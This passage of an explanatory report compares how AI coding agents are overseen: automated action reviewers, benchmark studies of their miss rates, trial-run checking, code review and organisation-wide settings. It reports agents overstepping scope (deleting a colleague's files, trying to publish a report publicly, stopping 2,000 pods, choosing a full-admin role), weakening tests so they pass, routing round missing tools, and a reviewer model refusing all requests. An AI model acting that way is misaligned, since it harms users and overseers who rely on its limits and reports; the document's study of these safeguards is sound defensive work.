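The 99.3% recall covers three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them too minor to block, and that they often agreed with its rating. If so, some of the apparent misses come from disagreement over what counts as dangerous.

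### Two designs compared

The table compares the two products as their documentation describes them.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder | Requests to leave the sandbox, and calls to outside tools that need approval |
| Agent's explanations | Removed | Visible messages included, hidden reasoning left out |
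| Tool results | Removed | Included where relevant |
| Further checks | The harness supplies selected facts, such as the state of the repository | The reviewer can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| At the limit | Asks the user, if there is one | Ends the agent's turn |

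The designs fail in different cases. A command that deletes the wrong file inside the project folder would normally go to Claude Code's classifier, which might stop it. In Codex's default sandbox, the same command would run without review, but the sandbox still confines every command that runs this way. Claude Code's sandbox is a separate option, so a command that the classifier wrongly approves may run without any boundary around it.

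OpenAI's reviewer receives more information about what the agent is acting on than Anthropic's classifier does, but some of it comes from sources that an attacker or the agent itself can influence, which makes the reviewer easier to mislead. Both companies also screen for planted instructions. Anthropic runs a separate probe on tool results, and OpenAI instructs its reviewer to look for actions that follow untrusted content.

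The published error rates don't show which design is better because they come from different tests. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real ones. The Anthropic classifier's miss rate varied with the test set, falling to 5.7% on synthetic attempts to send data out. The false-positive figures aren't comparable either, because OpenAI's seven denials in 10,000 actions include any correct denials, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% counts only blocks of harmless actions.

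### When the user doesn't state the limits

The misses that Anthropic examined suggest that authorisation is the harder judgement, and outside researchers have tested it directly. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for operations work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves something open, such as exactly which files the agent may delete.

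Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because many actions never reached the classifier. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. When the command-line tool they expected was missing, agents often edited a file to get the same result. The classifier reviewed the other 160 actions, missing 70.3% of those that went too far and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

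Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads differ. Anthropic's 52 cases came from its employees' normal sessions, while every request in the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous. The benchmark also counts the file edits that auto mode leaves for people to review later through version control. That review may come too late if the file controls something outside the repository.

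In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 requests to find out why reviewers miss so many out-of-scope actions. They tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. None blocked these actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

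In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool result.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

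| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the reviewers had more information, not because they had become stricter. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the scope stated.

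The reviewers are not at fault for every original miss, since they can't enforce rules they were not given. But Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the classifier should have stopped more of the agent's guesses about which files to delete.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 77 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Trębacz and colleagues had found that stronger models were better at judging both risk and intent, but that result came from OpenAI's own tests. For Claude Code, replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. False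 blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

Tool results helped the reviewers only once the scope was clear. Yang and colleagues had nine models review the actions under the same procedure. With the original requests, adding tool results changed the miss rate from 58% to 62%. With the scope stated, adding them cut the rate from 9% to 2%. The effect was strongest for cancelling jobs by number, because the owner's name appeared only in an earlier tool result. In these cases, hiding tool results from the classifier, as Anthropic does, measurably raises the miss rate. The study didn't include planted instructions in the reviewer's input, so it doesn't measure how much hiding tool results protects against them.

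An automated reviewer may approve an action even when it recognises that the action is unauthorised. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them. In explaining 15 of those 16 approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible or small.

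The rates are rough. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16. For Codex, the researchers also required approval for commands inside the sandbox, so 93% is not Auto-review's miss rate in its normal role. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete, whereas a real user might forget the limit that matters. Still, the improvement was large for every product.

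### Judging a command by its effects

A reviewer can know exactly what the user authorised and still not know what a command will do. For example, `make clean && make` normally removes old build files and recompiles the project, but the project's Makefile defines the steps, so in some projects the same command could also delete the source code and its history.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system called CAPER that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's container, which has no network access, then runs the command there, records what it does and withholds the output from the agent. Software condenses the record, typically from tens of kilobytes to about one, into a report of changed files, attempted connections and any credentials read.

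A model then compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output, so the command doesn't have to run twice. If it refuses, CAPER restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. FlowSh also holds back file changes until a command finishes, but it applies fixed rules to labels, whereas CAPER relies on a model to judge whether the effects fit the task.

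The researchers used two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 development tasks that can cause harm such as leaking a credential. YoloFS-Ext, which the researchers built by extending an earlier benchmark, has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each of these tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command, so blocking that version is a false alarm.

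| Approval method | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent, harness and reviewing model. CAPER reduced harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext. The larger gain is less surprising given that the researchers designed YoloFS-Ext around harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. They ran auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the auto mode results are for Anthropic's design with other companies' models.

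The main benefit of running the command was fewer false alarms. When the same model instead read the relevant files and predicted a command's effects, harm on YoloFS-Ext fell to 3.9%, lower than with CAPER. But the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, because predicting left it unsure what would happen and it usually refused. When it had a report of what had actually happened, it blocked only 1.0% of them.

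CAPER added about half a second to each command it allowed, on top of a median of 3.2 seconds for the decision. The bigger obstacle is that CAPER has to isolate the trial run from the network, because restoring a snapshot can't recall data that has already left the machine. Many programming tasks need to download something or contact a service. A single trial also can't guarantee that a program will behave the same way next time. Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test CAPER against attackers who adapt to it.

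The CAPER paper leaves Codex out of its comparison because most of the harm in its benchmarks happens inside the workspace, where Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, doesn't check commands. A system like CAPER could therefore complement Auto-review, but it would have to review many commands that now run immediately.

### Warnings and defaults

Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises users to review sensitive operations themselves, particularly changes to production systems. OpenAI calls Auto-review an improvement for long-running work but "not a deterministic security guarantee", and its own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox without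 making a request.

The companies nevertheless differ on who gets an automated reviewer by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as an optional research preview, available first to customers on the Team plan. In August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. Recent versions extend this to interactive sessions on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Claude Code still starts in manual mode for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law and for automated runs with no mode set.

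In Codex, the user remains the default reviewer. *权限*, OpenAI's Chinese-language permissions page, recommends starting most tasks in the mode that asks the user for approval. People who want Auto-review in the desktop app must enable it in the settings and then select it. OpenAI's staff adopted it quickly, and by the end of April 2026 it accounted for most of their use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed.

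## Code review before a change is merged

Approving an agent's actions doesn't mean the resulting code is sound. A reviewer may be right to let an agent edit a login page and run the tests, but the finished page may still accept any password. Code review checks the result. The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues review the work afterwards as one way of overseeing their agents.

### From branch to merge

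The agent normally makes its changes on a branch, which leaves the main version of the code unchanged. Someone then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. The pull request shows the diff and collects comments, test results and approvals.

Automated checks usually come first. Tests run the program and compare its behaviour with what the developers expect. Static analysis searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it, such as a database query built from unchecked user input. Secret scanning looks for text in the format of a password or access key. If it finds a real key, someone has to revoke it, because deleting it from the latest version still leaves it in the branch's earlier commits (saved sets of changes).

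Tests detect only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and the agent may have written the tests itself or weakened a failing test to make it pass. Static analysis can detect an unsafe query, but it usually can't detect that a page should be restricted to administrators if that rule isn't in the code. A human reviewer who knows what the change is for can catch both inadequate tests and missing access restrictions.

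A protected branch makes these steps mandatory. Administrators set conditions for merging, such as passing tests and an approval from someone other than the author, and the hosting service blocks any merge that doesn't meet them. Without this protection, an agent with a developer's credentials could change the main branch directly.

### The Copilot cloud agent

GitHub publishes a list of risks and mitigations for its Copilot cloud agent, which works on a task remotely and prepares the result for review. As of April 2026, only people with write access to a repository could start the agent, and comments from anyone else never reached it. The agent could push changes to only one branch, either an existing pull request's branch or a new one created for the task. A firewall also limited its internet access.

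Before the agent completes a pull request, it runs several checks on its own code and tries to fix any problems they find. CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, looks for security flaws. Another check compares newly added packages with a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities. Secret scanning looks for keys, and a separate model-based reviewer also reviews the code. These checks are on by default and need no paid security licence, but users can turn them off.

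The agent cannot mark its draft pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. A person has to review and merge the work, and the person who requested it cannot approve it. Otherwise a developer could get around a rule requiring a second person's approval by approving code they had asked the agent to write. GitHub does not describe a similar ban on the requester merging the work, so they can apparently do so once a colleague has approved it.

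Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* states that the agent does not create a pull request automatically and leaves that decision to the user, whereas GitHub's page refers to draft pull requests created by the agent. Both pages say that the agent cannot merge its own work.

GitHub also delays some automated checks. Projects often run their tests through GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripted workflows when the code changes. By default, these workflows don't start on the agent's changes until someone with write access has inspected the code and clicked a button. GitHub says that workflows can have special privileges and access to secrets, and tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the files that define them. If an agent altered such a file, the workflow could cause harm when it ran, before anyone had decided whether to merge.

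Because of the delay, the first person to look at the change may not have the project's test results. Administrators can let the workflows start automatically, which gives reviewers the results sooner but lets the agent's code run before anyone has read it.

Two other measures help reviewers see what the agent read and did. GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from the issues and comments it passes to the agent, so an attacker can't easily plant an instruction that people reading the same page would miss. Each of the agent's commits names Copilot as the author and the requester as co-author, and links to a session log where reviewers can look up how the agent arrived at a change.

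### How often AI-written code is insecure

The rate of security flaws depends heavily on the task. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested the original GitHub Copilot on 89 programming scenarios designed so that a known type of flaw was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable.

Later benchmarks test both whether code works and whether it is secure. For *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues had models write server applications for 392 tasks, then tested whether the applications worked and tried to exploit them. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could exploit about half of the programs that worked.

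In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 200 feature requests from existing projects, all of which human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. The agent SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. About five in six of the working solutions were therefore vulnerable despite passing the functional tests.

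The figure is weak evidence of whether agents are worse than people, because the researchers selected tasks on which people had already failed. It also doesn't estimate the rate in everyday work, where many changes don't affect security. Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 are several generations old, so current agents may do much better.

Companies that sell code scanners publish similar figures. Veracode reported in 2025 that 45% of code samples from more than 100 models contained a security flaw, based on 80 tasks chosen because a flaw was possible. Veracode identified the flaws with its own scanner and has a commercial interest in a high number. A scanner also can't confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaws it finds, whereas BaxBench confirmed this by carrying out attacks.

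### Review by a second model

Agents can produce code faster than people can read it, so developers increasingly have a model review it first. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., OpenAI, December 2025) describes in unusual detail a version of Codex trained to find bugs in proposed changes. This reviewer is separate from Auto-review, which evaluates actions.

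Most earlier model-based reviewers received only the diff, or sometimes the diff and a few surrounding lines. This is fast, but the problem may be in code outside the diff. Suppose an agent changes a function so that it returns nothing when a customer's record is missing. The new lines look reasonable, but a billing program in another folder calls the function and crashes if it gets no record. A reviewer that can search the repository can find that program, and one that can also run code can confirm the crash.

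OpenAI had people evaluate AI-written reviews of recent commits from popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. A GPT-5 model that could also read the repository and run code caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training specifically for code review improved the results further.

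Even so, a reviewer that reports more suspected bugs will usually be wrong more often. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where *P* is a probability and *C* a cost. Say that a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm costs another ten minutes in lost time and trust. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is then worth 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 minutes. At 20%, it is worth 12 − 10 − 8 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should keep quiet.

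OpenAI accepted a modest increase in missed bugs to reduce false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. That makes sense for ordinary bugs, but the same formula supports a different setting for serious security flaws. If missing a flaw would lose 100 hours instead of one, the comment is worth making even if it has only about a one in 300 chance of being right. Developers can instruct the tool to report only the most critical problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between. A team working on a payment system might reasonably accept more false alarms than a team writing an internal report.

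Within OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

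These figures measure whether people found the comments useful, not how many bugs the reviewer missed. A developer may also change the code to satisfy a comment that was wrong, especially when Codex makes the edit. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, but gives no numbers.

When the same underlying model writes and reviews code, it may overlook its own mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's useful comments on Codex's code with those on human code, and conclude that it is similarly effective on both. However, in a test on known bugs from OpenAI's own code, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in model-written code, and its performance on model-written code fell faster when it had less computation.

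Shared blind spots would explain this difference, but so would harder bugs in the model-written code. The test can't show which explanation is right because it contains only problems that an earlier model raised and people confirmed. It leaves out any bug that both the earlier model and the people missed.

The Linux kernel project has since adopted model-based review on a large scale. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the project introduced a review bot called Sashiko, and that a developer announced in August 2026 that there was a budget for using Meta's models. The developers run several leading models on each patch (a proposed change) to filter out problems that a model has invented. Different models may also have different blind spots, although they could share some.

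According to a post on the aggregator bubbles.town, Sashiko's published results show that it found 53.6% of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed and that later needed fixing. If that figure is accurate, model review adds a good deal to human review, but the post gives no false-alarm rate. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could treat a clean report as a guarantee and stop reading the code.

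### How people review AI-assisted code

Some evidence suggests that people already review AI-assisted changes less. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compares about 23,800 pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent to about 169,000 that people wrote without one, all from the same open-source projects and period. It groups these people by how much of the project's existing code they had written. The table covers only the merged pull requests.

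| Author's share of existing code | Written with | Comments per pull request | Reviews per pull request | No feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of contributors | AI agent | 0.68 | 0.62 | 61% | 1.03 days |
| | No agent | 2.58 | 4.98 | 15% | 2.32 days |
| Lower half of contributors | AI agent | 0.62 | 0.03 | 58% | 0.62 days |
| | No agent | 2.53 | 4.76 | 23% | 1.82 days |
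| None | AI agent | 0.18 | 0.15 | 87% | 0.18 days |
| | No agent | 2.99 | 5.52 | 23% | 3.68 days |

79% of the merged pull requests written with an agent had no comment or review from another person, compared with 20% of those written without one. The gap was widest for authors with no earlier code in the project, who would probably need the most supervision. Their AI-assisted pull requests were merged after about four hours on average.

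Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use agents mostly for easy tasks, which need less discussion, but they did not test this. They measured each person's share of the code just before the project's first AI-assisted pull request, so someone who joined later counts as a newcomer even if they became a leading developer. Such a person might have permission to merge their own work, which would explain both the speed and the lack of comments. Human authors may also have checked the agent's code carefully before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace in the data.

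Reviewers do not seem to approve AI-written changes automatically. Gao and colleagues also examined about 8,600 pull requests submitted by bots with no human author. Only 55% were merged, and only 1.3% were closed without any human feedback. Reviewers may trust work too much when it has a person's name on it, or that person may really have checked it. The study doesn't measure bugs, so it can't show whether the lighter review did any harm.

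In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) kept the code constant and varied only what reviewers believed about who wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before October 2021, but some participants saw certain segments labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same segments without the label.

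Participants spent longer looking at code with the label. The difference was about five seconds on top of 15 for one six-line segment, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line segment. But their eyes jumped about the same distance between points with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. The eye-tracking data didn't support several participants' belief that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

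Reviewers may have spent the extra time because the label also highlighted the segment and quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced it, rather than because they were suspicious of AI. Fourteen participants used that prompt in their review, and some kept looking back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. Any highlighted code with a description attached might get the same attention. The researchers planted faults in the files but chose not to measure how many each person found, so the experiment doesn't show whether the label improved the reviews.

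The two studies are compatible because Khojah and colleagues asked every participant to review the code, whereas most of the AI-assisted pull requests that Gao and colleagues examined showed no sign of review by a second person. A protected branch can require an approval before merging, which ensures that someone has the job of reviewing but not that they read the code closely. Even developers who do read code closely often approve an agent's actions without a close look.

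### The Linux kernel's sign-off rule

Gao and colleagues found that few projects had written rules for AI contributions. Even among 145 repositories whose documents mentioned agents, only 19 gave any guidance on using them. The Linux kernel has since become one of the best-known projects with written rules.

The policy grew out of a discussion at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a meeting of the people who decide which changes enter the kernel. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, an article from It's FOSS, reports that the maintainers agreed that a human should be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose the tools they used, and that they did not want purely machine-generated submissions. The resulting document shipped with Linux 7.0.

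The central rule in the current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* is that AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line at the end of a patch. With this line, a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents may not add it because only a human can legally make that certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

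The document also includes rules to reduce the work that agents create for maintainers. An assistant that finds a bug must normally try to reproduce it, write a fix and test it, and must state anything it could not do. It must never send a report itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports, many of which are wrong.

The Linux kernel's rule for disclosing AI help has changed more than once. At first, a patch written with AI help was supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) argued in a patch to the policy that naming the model gave companies free advertising and was of little use to maintainers. The kernel documentation then called for only the words "Assisted-by: LLM".

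By October, several leading Linux maintainers wanted to remove the tag disclosing AI use altogether. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in a recent development cycle carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others ignored it, so maintainers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, replied that clear expectations are useful even if some people disregard them. Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, argued that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they use.

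The change had not been merged when Linuxiac reported the dispute, but the current document no longer mentions the tag. Contributors may still have to disclose AI use in another way. A participant on the kernel mailing list, replying to a patch that would remove the tag, pointed out that a separate document on generated content calls for contributors to disclose code-generation tools, and the October proposal did not change that document. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a patch was made and suggest describing this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

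A cover letter gives the reviewer the information when it is most useful, but it is not part of the permanent record attached to each change. LPAR objects that people investigating a defect years later will find it hard to tell whether AI wrote the code. They often couldn't have told before either, because only about one commit in ten was tagged. The sign-off rule avoids this problem because it applies to every patch, whether or not AI was involved.

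### Senior approval at Amazon

Amazon reportedly adopted a review rule that depends on knowing which changes are AI-assisted. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages affecting Amazon's online store, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon disputed the connection with AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code that AI had written.

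If Amazon is right about the causes, reviewing AI-written code more strictly would not have prevented those outages. Senior approval could still catch other mistakes, because an experienced engineer is more likely to know which parts of a system depend on the one being changed. But the rule relies on engineers to say when they have used AI, and the use of tags in the kernel suggests that many won't. If they all did, the rule might cover nearly every change a junior engineer makes, since most developers in JetBrains' survey used agents every week. Senior engineers would then have far more code to read and less time for each change.

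## Organisation-wide settings, identity and logs

Amazon's review rule depends on engineers' cooperation, but the harness can enforce some other rules automatically. Managed settings let an administrator choose a configuration for everyone that individual users cannot override. If the administrator turns off full-access mode, for example, a developer in a hurry cannot switch to it.

### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

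*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) reproduces parts of the configuration the company uses for its own staff. A requirements file sets limits that users cannot override, and an ordinary settings file contains other choices, such as having Auto-review answer requests to leave the sandbox.

One requirement limits the sandbox to read-only mode or a mode that also lets commands write to the workspace. This rules out full access, so nobody can remove the sandbox to get past an error. OpenAI also lets Codex write to the `~/development` folder. This avoids an approval request whenever a task involves a second project, but it lets an agent working on one project change all the others in that folder.

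Under the network policy, Codex can reach expected destinations without asking, cannot reach blocked ones and needs approval for any others. OpenAI's example allows its own domains and a Microsoft login page, and blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. Blocking a site instead of leaving it unlisted prevents a person or model from approving access by mistake. Another requirement limits web searches to OpenAI's stored index, so staff can't switch to live results.

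One setting in the example lets Codex contact programs on the developer's own computer, such as a test server. OpenAI's documentation for the equivalent user setting indicates that it also allows access to private networks. A company with sensitive internal services could permit individual local addresses instead.

Command rules determine which commands may run outside the sandbox. Codex compares the opening words of a command with stored patterns, then allows the command, blocks it or asks for approval. OpenAI's two published rules allow commands that display pull requests on GitHub and commands that inspect programs running on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. OpenAI also uses rules to stop certain dangerous commands but doesn't list those commands.

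One of the permitted commands, `kubectl get`, can display stored passwords if the developer's account has access to them, so the rule's safety depends on how limited that account's permissions are.

OpenAI keeps Codex's login credentials in the system keyring, the operating system's protected store, so a program that copies Codex's settings folder doesn't get them. The keyring also holds the credentials that connect Codex to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. It doesn't protect other keys that a developer has left in ordinary files.

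Staff must log in through ChatGPT and use OpenAI's workspace. With a personal account, a developer could work outside the workspace's policies and leave no record in its compliance logs. The published examples put these login settings in the ordinary settings file, not the requirements file, and OpenAI doesn't explain what stops staff from changing them. A company that copies the examples needs to check that its developers can't edit these settings.

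The configuration covers the desktop app, the command-line version and the editor extension, and OpenAI can test variations of it on particular teams. The post gives no figures on how often these limits stopped a dangerous action.

### Managed settings in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot both accept policies from the vendor's server, the device-management software that companies use to configure laptops, and a file on each machine. Anthropic's documentation and GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* describe controls with similar names, but the two products combine them differently.

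| | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Priority, highest first | Server, device management, file | Device management, server, file |
| More than one allow list | Developers can add to the managed list unless the administrator locks it | An action must be on every list to skip the prompt |
| When the reviewing model objects | Blocks the action, and the agent looks for another way | Asks the developer |
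| Different rules for different teams | Separate files or profiles, or server settings for each group | Team files that replace the parts an administrator has opened to change |

Copilot and Claude Code rank sources of settings differently, which is easy to miss. If a company sends strict settings through device management and looser ones through the vendor's server, Copilot will mostly follow the strict settings and Claude Code the loose ones. When GitHub (2026) introduced delivery through device management, it explained that the highest-ranked source in Copilot normally "wins outright". Both products make exceptions for some restrictions. For example, any source can turn off Copilot's full-access mode, and no other source can turn it back on.

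Copilot also has ask rules, which require the developer's approval even in full-access mode. If an administrator writes one for `git push`, the developer must approve every push, even after approving an identical one a minute earlier. An organisation could therefore let agents do most tasks without approval but still require it before code leaves the machine.

Turning off full-access mode no longer ensures that a person reviews every request. A July 2026 version of GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* said that it would ensure a person reviewed each command, file access and web request. In October, GitHub (2026) made assisted permissions generally available, a mode in which a model approves requests it classifies as clearly safe and passes the rest to the developer. Turning off full-access mode doesn't turn off assisted mode, so an organisation that wants people to answer every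 request has to turn off both.

An administrator needs three settings to make Copilot's sandbox mandatory. With `enabled` alone, the sandbox is on by default, but a developer can turn it off for the session when Copilot asks to run a command outside it. Setting `allowBypass` to false removes that option. Adding `failIfUnavailable` stops the agent from working if the sandbox can't start. An administrator who sets only `enabled` might reasonably believe that every command runs in a sandbox.

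Copilot's server policy is a file in a private repository, so colleagues can review policy changes as they would code. GitHub (2026) suggests making the repository visible to staff so that they can propose changes. Teams can also replace settings that the administrator has opened to them. A team's sandbox settings replace the administrator's entire set, so a file meant to relax one limit will remove the others unless it repeats them.

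### When a policy fails to apply

A mistake in a policy can stop everyone from working or leave everyone unprotected. If a managed settings file for Claude Code isn't valid JSON, Claude Code won't start. This disrupts work, but the administrator soon hears about it.

If the settings file is valid but one value is wrong, the result depends on the setting. Claude Code still enforces the ban on full-access mode if the value for that ban is invalid. But it ignores an invalid value for the setting that stops work when the sandbox is unavailable, because otherwise one typo could stop every developer in the company. Commands may then run without the sandbox on a machine where it can't start. Before version 2.1.283, a single invalid value could make Claude Code discard almost all of the sandbox settings.

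An administrator might restrict access to the settings file so tightly that developers' accounts can't read it. If no other policy is present, Claude Code then starts without any policy. Its diagnostic commands report the problem, but developers have little reason to run them, so it can go unnoticed.

One valid policy can also override another. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. If a security team installs a detailed policy file on every laptop and someone later sets a single option in Anthropic's online console, Claude Code ignores nearly all of the file without warning. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead, but then the lower-ranked sources' allow rules also apply.

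Copilot blocks access when some of its settings are invalid. According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), it blocks MCP servers if the list of permitted servers is malformed. The command-line version of Copilot also blocks full access if the setting that controls it has an unrecognised value.

These safeguards work only if the policy reaches the developer's machine. If a developer has Copilot licences from two organisations and selects one for billing, the other's server policy doesn't apply. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the server policy when a user signs in and refreshes it hourly, so a new restriction can take up to an hour to arrive. An administrator can require a fresh download at startup, but developers then need a network connection to begin work.

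Claude Code has similar gaps. Sessions on Anthropic's cloud servers don't read the policy on a developer's laptop, so they need server-managed settings. Claude Code's settings also have no effect on another company's agent installed on the same machine.

Administrators can check which settings have reached a device. In Claude Code, the `/status` command shows which settings source is in use and which were skipped, and `claude doctor` lists the settings entries that were dropped. For VS Code, Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes a command that shows the value in force and where it came from. GitHub recommends trying a policy on a small group of devices first.

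### What named companies have disclosed

Most public information about customers' settings comes from the vendors. In August 2026, Anthropic named four companies that run auto mode as their production default. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees through managed settings and no longer depends on lists of permitted commands that staff maintained by hand. Anthropic doesn't say whether employees can switch to another mode.

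Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards skipping permission checks. Gusto reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included a denial. An Adobe team uses agents to build and check the company's pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries, and Nuro leaves research agents running overnight. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro review the finished pull requests, so auto mode is not the only check.

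Anthropic chose which customers to feature, and none of the four disclosed how many dangerous actions got through or how many incidents they had before and after the change. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests, but the developers who adopted it may already have been the most active.

Anthropic gives more detail about its own staff, who also have auto mode as the default. It describes three actions that the automated reviewer blocked:

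- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
- Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control.

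A default set by an administrator would have helped in all three cases, because none of them required an attacker or a careless choice of settings by the user. But a list of successful blocks does not show how many similar actions the reviewer missed.

### What agent logs add

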